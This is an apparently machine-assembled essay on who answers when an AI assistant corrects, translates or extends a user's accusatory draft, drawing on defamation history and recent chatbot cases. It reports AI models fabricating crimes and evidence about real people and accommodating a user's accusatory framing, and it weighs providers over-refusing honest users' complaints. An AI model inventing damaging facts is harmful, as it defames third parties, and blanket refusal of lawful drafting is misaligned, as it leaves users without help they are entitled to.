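# When an AI assistant should refuse to extend a user's own text

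## What it means to extend a user's text, and who might answer for it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude do much of their work on existing text. People paste in an email, an essay or a complaint and ask the assistant to correct, translate, finish or strengthen it. David Deming, a co-author of OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, reported in his newsletter forklightning that editing or critiquing supplied text made up 10.6 percent of all messages and translation another 4.5 percent. Together these were more than half of all requests for writing help, and United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the share at two-thirds. Nearly all of this is harmless. Occasionally, though, the finished text defames someone, defrauds someone or puts someone in danger, which raises the question of whether the user who started the text, the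 company behind the assistant, or both should answer for it. Courts have considered versions of this question for printers, newspapers and accomplices, and moral philosophers have considered it for anyone who helps another person do wrong.

Suppose a user writes about a colleague: "Martin Hale is a theif. On Thursday the staff fund was £140 short, and only he had the key. It was not the first time." The user asks the assistant first to correct the spelling, then to translate the draft into Spanish, then to write the next two paragraphs, and finally to supply some details that support it. The draft doesn't establish whether Hale took the money.

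Transformation means reworking supplied text without adding substance. Correcting the spelling of the user's accusation against Hale is transformation, and so is translating it into Spanish, because neither adds a claim about him. Extension means adding new content to a text the user began, which can be anything from a polite closing line to a fabricated witness. Writing two more paragraphs of the accusation would be extension. They might only ask the manager to look into the fund, or they might describe Hale letting himself into the office after hours. The user has given no supporting details, so the assistant would have to invent any that it included.

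The four requests fall on a longer scale of contribution:

| Degree | What the assistant does with the Hale draft | Source of the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Copies the three sentences unchanged into an email | The user |
| Transforming | Corrects "theif", or translates the draft | The user |
| Improving | Makes the accusation clearer or more forceful | The user, though some emphasis and inference may be new |
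| Continuing | Writes the next two paragraphs | The user sets the direction and the assistant fills it in |
| Originating | Supplies a date, a witness or an earlier theft | The assistant |

Real requests can fall between these rows. An assistant asked to make a draft more forceful might change "only he had the key" to "only he could have taken it". This adds no new event, but it turns a suspicion into an assertion. Researchers who classify students' requests face the same difficulty. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) distinguishes between requests to write a sentence or paragraph from the student's idea and requests to revise existing text, because students who asked for revisions had not explicitly asked for any change to the underlying ideas. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the examples of mere rewording include a student's request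 to reword a passage "to add details" about how $11,000 was spent, on food, decorations, tent rentals and hired help. That request adds substance to the passage, but the student supplied it. The amount of new wording is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant has contributed. Who first made each assertion is a better guide, and software can keep at least a rough record of that. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) describes InkSync, a writing tool that logs the origin of every edit and checks whether added text brings new information into the document, so that someone can verify it.

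### How a model continues a text

The language model inside an assistant produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the conversation so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again on the lengthened text. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, stress that this lets a model generate new content instead of copying someone else's, and also lets it make things up.

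A model uses the same procedure to correct spelling and to invent details. Complaints that say "It was not the first time" tend to go on to an earlier occasion, so a sentence beginning "In March" is a likely continuation whether or not anything happened in March. The result can look well documented. Henderson and his co-authors observed that false reports of crimes resembled real ones and even included invented quotations from reputable publications. In one of their examples, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely claimed that a court had found Lemley, one of the co-authors, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and the co-authors suggest that this association was enough to produce the claim. GPT-4 did not repeat the error, but better models have not removed the underlying problem. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*,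 still describe the output as plausible text and not verified claims, and they add that models tend to accommodate the user's framing. A user who asks for details that support an accusation is giving the model about as strong a framing as possible.

A model processes every word of the draft, whereas a printer can set a page of type without taking in what it means. This doesn't settle whether anyone knows what the draft contains, since no employee of the company has looked at it. The model also has little to check the draft against. An assistant with web search can look up public records, but no website shows what was in the staff fund on Thursday. The assistant usually can't see where the text goes next, either. The user might take it to the personnel department, send it to forty colleagues, or delete it.

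### Who might answer

Four parties matter in most cases. The user began the text and normally decides what to do with it. The provider is the company that develops or offers the assistant. Often a business also deploys the model, such as an employer that builds it into the office email program, and may set its own instructions. The fourth party is the person harmed, here Hale. More than two companies can be involved. House Bill 469, introduced in the Ohio Legislature, separately defines the developer who designs an AI system, the manufacturer who supplies it and the owner, a term broad enough to cover anyone who deploys or operates it.

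*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the chatbot service Character.AI, found that users disagree about whom to hold responsible for a chatbot's output. The study also points out that older platforms such as social media sites host what their users write, whereas a chatbot company's own system creates the risky content. Extending a user's text doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the finished message about Hale would be partly the user's and partly the system's.

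In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to someone other than the person it is about, so a single reader is enough. Henderson and colleagues argue that an AI system that answers a user's question with a falsehood about a third person has published it to the user, and that a user who passes it on publishes it again. If an assistant invents a theft in March, the claim could therefore count as published when it appears on the user's screen, before anyone else in the office has seen it.

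The same authors consider four prompts about a man named Brian Lee. If a user asks what the model can say about Lee, or what crimes he has committed, and the model describes an imaginary robbery, they regard the answer as a false factual assertion, though with slightly less confidence for the question about crimes. If the user asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, the user knows it is fiction, and a user who later presents it as fact is the one communicating a falsehood. The fourth prompt asks for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a particular robbery. They call it ambiguous because the output might be fiction made to order or invented evidence for something the user believes. The request for details about Hale is nearly the same as this fourth prompt.

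Whether the company has acted at all is also disputed. In copyright cases, courts have held that when software responds automatically to a request, the person making the request performs the act. Henderson and his co-authors expect courts to see generative AI differently and to treat designing a system that answers prompts as the company's own act, even though nobody at the company decides how to answer each prompt.

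The model cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. It also owns nothing, so a judgment against it would compensate no one. Some American states have written its lack of legal personhood into statute. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, weather or bodies of water. Idaho and North Dakota legislated earlier, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws of this kind. Its author, Tony Rost, objects that these laws permanently close a scientific question, but he accepts the concern that motivates many legislators, that companies will shift liability onto their software.

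That worry has some basis. Stanger and Schneier's *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026) recalls that in 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. Legal personhood for AI would not obviously help victims either. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, their owners could split an activity among many of them, each with little capital. Hale might then win his case but be unable to collect damages.

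Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Because it covers defendants who "used" the system, the Hale draft's author could not rely on that defence, and neither could the provider. Each may still offer evidence that the other was at fault, so the section leaves open how responsibility is divided among the people and companies involved.

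### Fault, liability and blame

What Hale would have to prove depends on which of the four main standards of fault applies. Strict liability is the easiest for him because the provider pays if its product wrongfully harmed him, and he doesn't have to prove knowledge, intent or carelessness. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* is about a proposal to put chatbot providers under this standard.

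Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Under California's general rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee restates it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care or skill, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. Hale's argument would concern the assistant's design, specifically whether a reasonable provider would have trained it not to invent evidence against a named private individual. Courts have treated careless words inconsistently. In the cases Henderson and colleagues collect, former employers who gave an administrator misleadingly good references faced liability after he sexually assaulted a student, but the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that wrongly depicted a deadly species as edible did not.

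Knowledge is harder to prove. The helper must have known the relevant fact, such as that the accusation was false or that the user meant to spread it. Staff at the provider surely know that *some* users write false accusations, but none of them has heard of Martin Hale. Some courts and statutes accept recklessness, the next level below knowledge, which means disregarding a serious risk.

Intent is the most demanding of the four, because the helper must have meant the wrong to happen. Henderson and his co-authors give the example of Hansen, who made nearly $2 million by falsely promising noncitizens that "adult adoption" would bring them US citizenship. They think OpenAI would be unlikely to face liability on the basis of intent unless it had purposefully set out to mislead immigrants, even though an immigrant who follows a chatbot's mistaken advice could end up in the same position as Hansen's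 victims.

The user is much easier to place on this scale. A user who invented Thursday's shortage knows it is false, while one who miscounted the money and jumped to a conclusion was at worst careless.

The standard also tends to be higher in criminal cases than in civil ones. In a civil case, the injured person, or sometimes a public authority, asks a court for damages or an order to stop, and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including a guilty state of mind for most serious offences. Florida is trying to use both routes against AI companies. It brought a case against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after widening an investigation to consider possible criminal charges, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). By September,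 the attorney general had also promised to push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026).

Being liable is different from being blameworthy. A provider under strict liability may owe Hale money even if nobody there did anything wrong, while a friend who polishes a cruel but entirely true letter may deserve blame without owing anything. A person's blame also need not match how much of the text they wrote. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who write with AI expose themselves to blame if things go wrong without earning matching praise if things go well. On that view, the user who typed three sentences about Hale and sent the longer message is open to blame for all of it.

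Several parties can be responsible for the same text. Germani and Spitale consider a user who tells a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works and then presents the result as an objective review of the evidence. They fault the user for the deceptive framing, the developer for a model that complies and fabricates references, and any institution that lets the text through unchecked. They insist that no party is less responsible because others are responsible too. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much responsibility each party bears.

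Stanger and Schneier propose a sharper rule, under which companies answer for what their systems produce "unless a human adopts the output as their own". The rule is clear enough when a chatbot volunteers a falsehood, but the exception could cancel it when an assistant helps with writing. A user who signs and sends the message about Hale has adopted every line, including a theft in March that the user hadn't heard of until the assistant added it.

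The difficulty is deciding which contributions shift responsibility towards the helper, and when that shift means an assistant should decline all or part of a request. American courts already ask something similar when they decide whether an online service materially contributed to what makes content unlawful, and OpenAI's rules for its models treat the transformation of supplied text as a separate category. Refusal can also harm honest users, since most people who bring an accusation to an assistant are not lying and some of them have been robbed. An assistant could refuse only part of the request by correcting "theif", translating the three sentences, and leaving a blank where the user asked for evidence.

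## Printers and publishers: liability for repeating another person's words

If a print shop had printed the user's accusation against Hale in 1900, Hale could have sued the printer as well as the user. Under English and American common law, everyone who took part in publishing a libel (a defamatory statement in writing) was liable for it, including the author, the editor, the newspaper's owner and the printer, so Hale could have sued whichever of them had money.

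Under section 578 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it first. Section 577 covers negligent as well as intentional publication. A newspaper that prints "a colleague says Martin Hale stole from the staff fund" can't defend itself by proving that a colleague said so, because what matters is whether Hale stole the money. English courts once gave some protection to people who named their source, but had stopped doing so by 1829. If naming the source were a defense, anyone could safely spread a lie by attributing it to somebody else, and a newspaper might carry it to ten thousand people who would never have heard the original. Booksellers and others who merely deliver printed matter are liable only if they knew or had reason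 to know of the libel.

Section 578 would be harsh if applied literally to an AI assistant, because the assistant would repeat the accusation even by translating the user's three sentences into Spanish or by returning a copy with "theif" corrected. Printers faced the same difficulty for centuries.

### From licensing to the contract printer

English governments first controlled printing by requiring official approval before a book could be printed, as under the Licensing Act of 1662. Printers were easier to catch than anonymous authors, since a press is heavy and hard to hide. In October 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the government's surveyor of the press, raided the workshop of a London printer named John Twyn and found sheets of a book arguing that the people could call a king to account and put him to death. Twyn would not name the author. L'Estrange testified that Twyn had called the text "mettlesome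 stuff", which gave the jury some evidence that he knew what he was printing. The jury convicted him of high treason in February 1664, and he was hanged, drawn and quartered. At the same sessions, juries convicted a bookseller, a bookbinder and another printer over other seditious works.

After Parliament let licensing lapse in 1695, prosecutors relied on the crime of seditious libel, which covered published criticism of the government, and continued to charge printers. In New York, the *New-York Weekly Journal* ran anonymous attacks on the governor, William Cosby, many of them by the lawyer James Alexander. The authorities jailed the paper's printer, John Peter Zenger, for more than eight months. At the trial in August 1735, his lawyer, Andrew Hamilton, conceded that Zenger had printed the articles and asked the jury to consider whether they were true. The court held that truth was no defence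 and that the jury had only to decide whether Zenger had published them, but the jury acquitted him. The verdict became famous but did not change the law, and printers remained liable for libels they admitted printing.

American law eventually changed for printers who don't read what they print. The leading example is *Maynard v. Port Publications, Inc.*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 1980. Port Publications wrote and published several newspapers and also printed other people's for a fee, including a Madison paper called *Take Over*. In February 1976, *Take Over* ran an article about Julie Maynard with a picture of her face on another woman's nude body. The *Take Over* staff had delivered the pages to Port as photographic negatives. Nobody at Port read the pages before transferring the images to metal plates, which took about half an hour, and running them on a press that could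 print about 20,000 copies an hour.

Maynard sued Port along with the people behind *Take Over*. The court held that liability for defamation requires fault, and that a participant in publishing is at fault only if it knew of the libel or had reason to know of it. It also held that a contract printer has no duty to inspect what it prints. The judges reasoned that a duty to read everything would turn printers into censors and raise their prices, and that small newspapers with low budgets would suffer most. They also thought the technology mattered, because a printer who set type by hand came into contact with the words, whereas Port had no need to look at them.

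Maynard argued that Port was an editor, with a duty to refuse libels, because it had twice refused to print photographs of nude men for *Take Over*. The court disagreed because Port had only been trying to comply with Wisconsin's obscenity laws. That reasoning helps an intermediary that occasionally turns down a job more than it helps an AI provider that trains its model to assess every request. The court also relied on the facts that Port had no need to process the words it printed and that no employee read them. An AI provider can say that no employee read the words, but not that its system had no need to process them.

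Port published its own newspapers and printed other people's under contract on the same premises, and the court looked at what it had done with the particular text. An assistant that corrects the user's spelling and then adds a theft in March that it made up has also done two different things, and there is no reason to give both the same label. In England, the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to someone involved only in printing, provided they took reasonable care, which the Wisconsin court did not require of Port.

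### Franklin's refusals

Printers had a moral argument for not answering for their customers' opinions long before courts relaxed the rule. Benjamin Franklin made it in *An Apology for Printers*, which he published in his newspaper, the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, on June 10, 1731. He had printed an advertisement for a voyage to Barbados that ended with a note barring "Black Gowns" from the ship, and some readers took this as an insult to the clergy.

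Franklin replied that people's opinions differ, that printers serve all sides who pay them, and that both sides of a dispute should have a hearing. Serving all sides gives printers "a vast Unconcernedness as to the right or wrong Opinions" in what they print. He argued that readers shouldn't assume a printer agrees with a customer. He also argued that readers shouldn't want printers to print only what the printers approve of, since the public would then have nothing to read except printers' opinions.

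Franklin wrote that he had always refused to print work that promoted vice or might do real injury to a person, even when customers offered him a lot of money. He was indifferent to the opinions in what he printed, and the injury he had in mind was to individuals. He would have printed a pamphlet attacking the clergy's theology, but probably not a handbill calling Martin Hale a thief.

True statements can injure people too, which is the weakness in this position. If Hale did take the £140, an accurate complaint to the manager might get him fired, but people should still be able to write one. Franklin could judge whether a handbill would hurt someone but usually not whether it was true, and an assistant reading a user's draft has the same problem. His rule works better for text that the helper makes up, because a helper who invents a witness knows there is no evidence for the witness. For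 the Hale draft, the rule is a stronger reason to decline to supply the details than to decline to fix the spelling.

### Why strict liability makes printers refuse

When James Joyce was trying to publish *Dubliners*, the printer of an obscene or libellous book in Britain and Ireland could face legal action alongside the publisher. The London publisher Grant Richards accepted the story collection in 1906, but his printer objected to "Two Gallants" and to passages elsewhere in the book. Richards asked for changes and later withdrew. A Dublin firm, Maunsel & Co., then accepted the book but began to worry about a disrespectful reference to Edward VII and the real businesses Joyce named. Its manager, George Roberts, asked Joyce for financial guarantees against lawsuits. In 1912 the printer, John Falconer, refused to release the finished sheets and destroyed them. Richards published the book in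 1914.

Joyce's novel *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* met the same resistance. Printers cut passages from the serial in the London magazine *The Egoist*, and when the magazine's editor, Harriet Shaw Weaver, tried to publish it as a book, one printer after another refused. Ezra Pound suggested leaving blank spaces and pasting in the missing passages on typewritten slips. B. W. Huebsch published the novel in New York in December 1916, and Weaver imported printed sheets from him for the British edition.

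Legal scholars call this collateral censorship: an intermediary suppresses someone else's lawful speech to protect itself from liability. Two inequalities show why it happens. A printer who answers for the contents accepts a job only if

fee > p × L

where the fee is what remains after paper, ink and wages, p is the chance that the job leads to liability, and L is what the printer would lose if it did. Society gains from the job if

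V > p × H

where V is the job's total value to the author, the readers and the printer, and H is the harm to the person defamed. Using the same p in both is a simplification, since a true accusation can bring a lawsuit and a false one can go unanswered.

Suppose an issue of a small newspaper would earn the printer $50 and is worth $1,000 to society as a whole, including the printer. There is a 1 percent chance that it contains a libel, which would do $20,000 of harm, and a court would make the printer pay that amount. The printer refuses the job because the expected liability, $200, is more than the $50 he would earn. Society would have been $800 better off on average if he had printed it, and 99 out of 100 such issues would have contained no libel.

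The damages in this example are set at the right level, but the printer still refuses because it bears the whole expected harm and receives only a twentieth of the value. If the newspaper could pay another $150 or more, the printer would take the job. The guarantees Roberts wanted from Joyce were an attempt at this kind of bargain. Such a bargain fails when the author is poor, or when most of the value goes to readers who pay little or nothing.

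Under the model, a printer may also accept a job that does more harm than good. For example, a leaflet might be worth $100 in total and have a 10 percent chance of doing $20,000 of harm to a shopkeeper who can't afford a serious lawsuit. If the printer expects to pay at most $400, its expected loss is $40, so it accepts the job for a $50 fee even though the expected harm is $2,000. The *Maynard* rule makes this worse because it reduces L to nearly zero for a printer that doesn't read what it prints. Such a printer accepts the leaflet as well as the small newspaper. The shopkeeper can still sue the author, as Julie Maynard sued the people behind *Take Over*, but may recover little if the author has no money.

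### Whether a provider is in the printer's position

An AI provider seems at first to have even more reason to refuse. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and makes 400 requests, so each request brings in 5 cents. Suppose also that one in every 100,000 requests to strengthen an accusation against a named person leads to a judgment that costs the provider $50,000. The expected loss is then 50 cents per request, ten times the revenue. On these invented figures, a provider that considered each request separately would refuse all 100,000 to avoid one judgment.

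But providers sell subscriptions, and a subscriber who gets a refusal may cancel. If one refusal in a hundred costs the provider a subscription worth $240 a year, the average refusal costs it $2.40 in revenue, well above 50 cents. One lost case could also have closed a small printing firm, whereas a company with millions of customers can treat occasional judgments as a running cost. So I would not assume that liability would make providers as timid as Joyce's printers. That depends on how often they lose in court and how much their users mind being refused.

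Other differences make a provider's refusals more worrying. An author could try another printer after one refused, as Joyce did for years, but a provider that changes its model's behaviour changes it for every user at once. Screening also takes little extra work because the model already processes the whole draft, so the effort of reading that protected Port does not hold a provider back.

The most important difference is that the assistant can write. Every printer in these examples could only print or decline to print what the customer had brought, so pressure on the printer restricted the customer's speech. If a court holds a provider liable for a false claim about a theft in March that its model invented, the provider can avoid such liability by not inventing thefts, and the user can still say everything they came to say. Collateral censorship is therefore a good argument against making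 providers liable for text that they correct or translate, but a poor one against making them liable for false facts that their systems add. Liability for additions might still lead a cautious provider to refuse the whole draft, but it could protect itself more easily by not adding false facts.

### Who has read the accusation

Hale also has to prove publication, and on this point an assistant differs from both a printer and a secretary. Two older cases about dictated letters show how little publication requires. In *Pullman v Hill* (1891), a company's managing director dictated a letter accusing members of another firm of obtaining money by false pretences. A clerk took it down in shorthand and typed it, and that firm's clerks opened and read it. The English Court of Appeal held that the company had published the letter to the clerks in both offices. The judges rejected the argument that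 businesses depended on dictation, but three years later the same court protected a solicitor who had dictated a letter on a client's behalf.

New York's highest court reached the same conclusion in *Ostrowe v. Lee* (1931). The defendant had dictated a letter accusing the plaintiff of theft and mailed it only to the plaintiff. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a libel is published "as soon as read by any one else", and the stenographer had read it when she transcribed her notes. Some other American courts disagreed when the person dictating and the stenographer worked for the same corporation, reasoning that the corporation was communicating only with itself.

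Dictating a letter to a stenographer counted as publication because she was a person who could understand the charge and think less of the plaintiff. When a user types the accusation against Hale into an assistant, no person at the provider reads it unless an employee happens to review the conversation. When the assistant returns the draft with "theif" corrected, the only reader is the user, who wrote it. On this reasoning, correcting a letter with an assistant involves less publication than dictating it to a secretary did in 1891.

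A false fact that the assistant adds is different, because the user hasn't heard it before. Translation can add one by accident. If the user writes in English that Hale held the key, and the assistant writes in Spanish that he used it, the assistant has made a new allegation. A user who doesn't read Spanish won't notice, so the colleagues who receive the message will be the first to understand it.

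### What courts have made of chatbots' false statements

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows why communicating a false statement to the user may not be enough for liability. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he gave it a link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not retrieve documents. After repeated attempts, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, and although Riehl had asked for a summary of an existing text, the accusation appeared in no document.

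A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial, on three grounds. The first was that no reasonable person would have taken the output as actual fact, given the record and the program's warnings, as *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT make mistakes, and established within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI acted with negligence or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). Third, he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

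This reasoning protects a provider best when the user is sceptical. It would probably also help with the Hale request, because a user who asks for supporting details about an office cash box ought to realise that the assistant cannot know them. But the argument covers only what the user believed. The forty colleagues who receive the message see no warning and don't know that software wrote part of it.

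Later plaintiffs have had more success. On July 24, 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a claim by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He listed 22 false outputs from Google's AI tools, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. She also declined to consider Google's warnings before she knew their wording and who had been shown them.

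To show publication, Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about statements they got from Google's AI and that, according to the AI's own output, 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot he accused of constant fabrication. The objection is fair, and the figure may well prove worthless as evidence, but at this stage the judge had to ask only whether the allegation was possible. Starbuck's evidence of notice looks stronger because he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 outputs came after those letters. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish that Google defamed him. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

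Another pending case may involve the losses that Walters lacked. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Minnesota company LTL LED alleges that customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI tool fabricated a statement about it, and it is seeking more than $100 million. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) calls the company Wolf River Electric and describes the alleged falsehood as a claim that the state attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. Krista Baughman, who also represents Starbuck, argues that protecting AI companies in such cases would leave victims with nobody to sue, because no human made the statement. Her argument is strong for a search summary that appears unprompted, but weaker for the Hale draft, because a person started that accusation and sent it.

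German courts have most directly drawn the line between repeating someone's words and composing new ones. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from associating a publishing house with scams and subscription traps. The publisher said the system had confused it with unrelated companies. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so was liable only after notice of an obvious violation, which is roughly how German law treats ordinary search results. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that, in the judges' view, the system had restructured its sources into a new account and made claims that none of them contained.

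The judges also addressed the collateral censorship argument, though they didn't use that term. German courts had spared search engines from broad monitoring duties because the internet would be unusable without search. As Vetrugno describes the ruling, that protection doesn't extend to AI summaries because the links already let people find what they need. This was an interim order to stop the statements, so, unlike Walters, the publisher did not have to prove negligence or financial loss. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

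None of these cases began with a user's own accusation. If the assistant invents a theft in March and the user sends it to forty colleagues, the user has plainly published it and is liable for repeating it, even though the assistant invented it. The provider's liability is less certain. Section 576 of the Restatement makes an original publisher liable for harm from repetition that it had reason to expect, and people usually ask for help with a message because they intend to send it. But that section applies only if the provider published a defamatory statement to the user, and the provider has a good argument that it did not if the user knew the theft was invented. Hale would then have to argue that the provider took part in the user's publication, as a printer does. That argument would depend, as *Maynard* did, on what the company knew, or had reason to know, about the text.

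## Distributors and newspapers that print advertisements: liability for what one knew or should have noticed

The test of what someone "knew, or had reason to know" grew out of a defence for people who carried, lent or sold printed matter that others had written. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet Limited* (1999), Mr Justice Morland of the High Court traced the defence to *Day v Bream* (1837), in which a porter at the coach office in Marlborough had delivered parcels of handbills that libelled a local man. The judge told the jury that the porter was liable on the face of it, because he had put the libel into circulation, and that he had to prove he didn't know what was in the parcels. If he had delivered them in the course of his work without knowing, the jury should find for him.

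The Court of Appeal applied the same principle to newspaper sellers in *Emmens v Pottle* (1885). A firm had sold copies of a paper called *Money* that contained a libel. The jury found that the firm didn't know about the libel and had not been negligent in missing it, according to Papers Past's *Law of Libel*, a newspaper report of the case. Lord Esher reasoned that the firm had not written or printed the libel and had only passed on a paper that contained it. To use this defence, a seller must show that it didn't know of the libel, that this wasn't due to carelessness, and that it had no reason to think the paper was likely to contain one. A seller of a paper notorious for printing scandal therefore can't rely on not having read the issue.

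Mudie's, a large London lending library, lost a libel case in 1900 over a book about the explorer Henry Stanley's search for Emin Pasha. The book libelled a man named Vizetelly. According to Quimbee's *Vizetelly v. Mudie's Select Library, Ltd*, the publisher put out notices about the problem and offered to replace the offending pages, but Mudie's went on lending and selling its copies. One of the proprietors testified that nobody there had read the book or known of the notices. The jury found for Vizetelly, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. Mudie's was liable because it should have noticed the recall, even though it had no duty to read every book it stocked.

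American law has the same rule in section 581 of the Restatement, but, as Morland pointed out, the plaintiff has to prove that the distributor was not innocent, whereas in England the distributor has to prove that it was. The British government defended the English approach in 1995, arguing that only the defendant knows exactly what care it took. That argument fits AI providers well, since Hale cannot find out how a company tested its model or what its software did with the user's draft.

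Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 modernised the English defence. A defendant must show that it was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement, that it took reasonable care, and that it neither knew nor had reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory publication. People who only print, copy, process or transmit a statement meet the first condition, but they still have to meet the other two.

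*Godfrey* shows how quickly a distributor can lose the defence. In January 1997 somebody posted an obscene message to an internet discussion group, forging the name of Laurence Godfrey, a physics lecturer. Godfrey faxed the managing director of Demon, an internet service provider that carried the group, and asked the company to remove the message. Demon could have deleted it but left it up for about ten more days. Morland held that Demon was not the message's author, editor or commercial publisher, but that it had no defence for the period after the fax arrived.

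Demon had compared itself to an equipment owner. It cited a New York case in which a judge remarked that IBM would not be liable for a libel typed on one of its leased typewriters, even if IBM had notice of it. Morland was unpersuaded because Demon had chosen to store the messages and could remove them. The comparison is even weaker for an assistant, which can choose whether to change the words.

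A fax or letter to the provider would rarely help Hale. Robby Starbuck could write to Google because its false answers about him had already reached other people and kept recurring. Hale doesn't know that a colleague is drafting an accusation, and once the forty recipients have it, the provider can't call it back. The distributor's rule can protect people like him only if the draft or the user's request is enough to put the provider on notice.

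### Why a bookseller may plead ignorance

In 1956 a court in Los Angeles sentenced Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old bookseller, to 30 days in jail for stocking a pulp novel called *Sweeter Than Life*. He had not read it, according to MTSU's article *Smith v. California*. A city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the owner knew the book's contents. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959).

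California had compared the ordinance to food laws, which can punish a grocer for selling tainted food however careful he was. Justice William Brennan accepted that the state could make food sellers "the strictest censors of their merchandise". But a bookseller under the same rule would stock only books he had inspected, and customers would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. This is the collateral censorship that kept Joyce out of print, and the Court treated it as a constitutional reason to require some proof of knowledge.

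The knowledge requirement is not very demanding. Brennan wrote that prosecutors didn't need a witness who had seen the bookseller reading the book, because a court could infer knowledge from the circumstances. He also left open whether a state might sometimes require a bookseller to investigate. Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result but thought it would do little to protect booksellers, since a city could add a few words about knowledge to its ordinance and go on jailing them.

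Brennan attributed the loss of lawful books to the limited amount that one person can read and the timidity of a person who faces jail. Only the timidity applies to an AI provider, because its model processes every draft anyway. But Smith could have judged *Sweeter Than Life* by reading it, whereas reading the Hale draft doesn't reveal whether it is true. A timid provider might therefore refuse true complaints along with false ones.

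### Two online services and the penalty for moderating

Courts first applied these categories to American online services in the 1990s. CompuServe offered its subscribers Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. The owners of a competing newsletter sued over statements in it, including one that called their business a "new start-up scam". *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1991) records that CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before subscribers could read it. According to Internet Library's summary of the ruling, the judge compared the service to a library, bookshop or newsstand and held that it was liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statements. The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did, so CompuServe won without a trial.

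Prodigy, a rival service, lost a similar argument in a New York state court in 1995. Anonymous users of its finance message board had accused a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, of fraud. Prodigy published content guidelines, used software to check all postings for offensive language, and appointed "Board Leaders" to enforce the guidelines. It had also compared itself to a newspaper in its publicity, according to Issues in Internet Law. The court held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher and therefore, as Quartz (2026) describes it, liable for every message it failed to catch.

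Prodigy's software screened for offensive words and could not detect whether a brokerage had defrauded anyone, but the court still counted it as a form of editorial control. On that reasoning, an AI provider that trained its model to refuse some malicious accusations would become liable for all the others, so the safest course would be to train it to refuse none. Congress removed this penalty for online services in 1996 through Section 230, although the statute covers only content that someone else provided.

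The Wisconsin court in *Maynard* had avoided the same mistake by asking what the printer had done with the particular text, which is a better question than whether a company moderates in general. Prodigy should not have been held liable for a financial accusation that none of its staff had approved just because it tried to keep out obscenities.

### Two advertisements in *Soldier of Fortune*

Publishing a paid advertisement is a closer precedent for an assistant's work than lending a library book. The customer writes the text, but the publisher's staff normally handle it before it appears and can suggest changes or reject it. Two murders in 1985 led American courts to ask when the staff had to do so.

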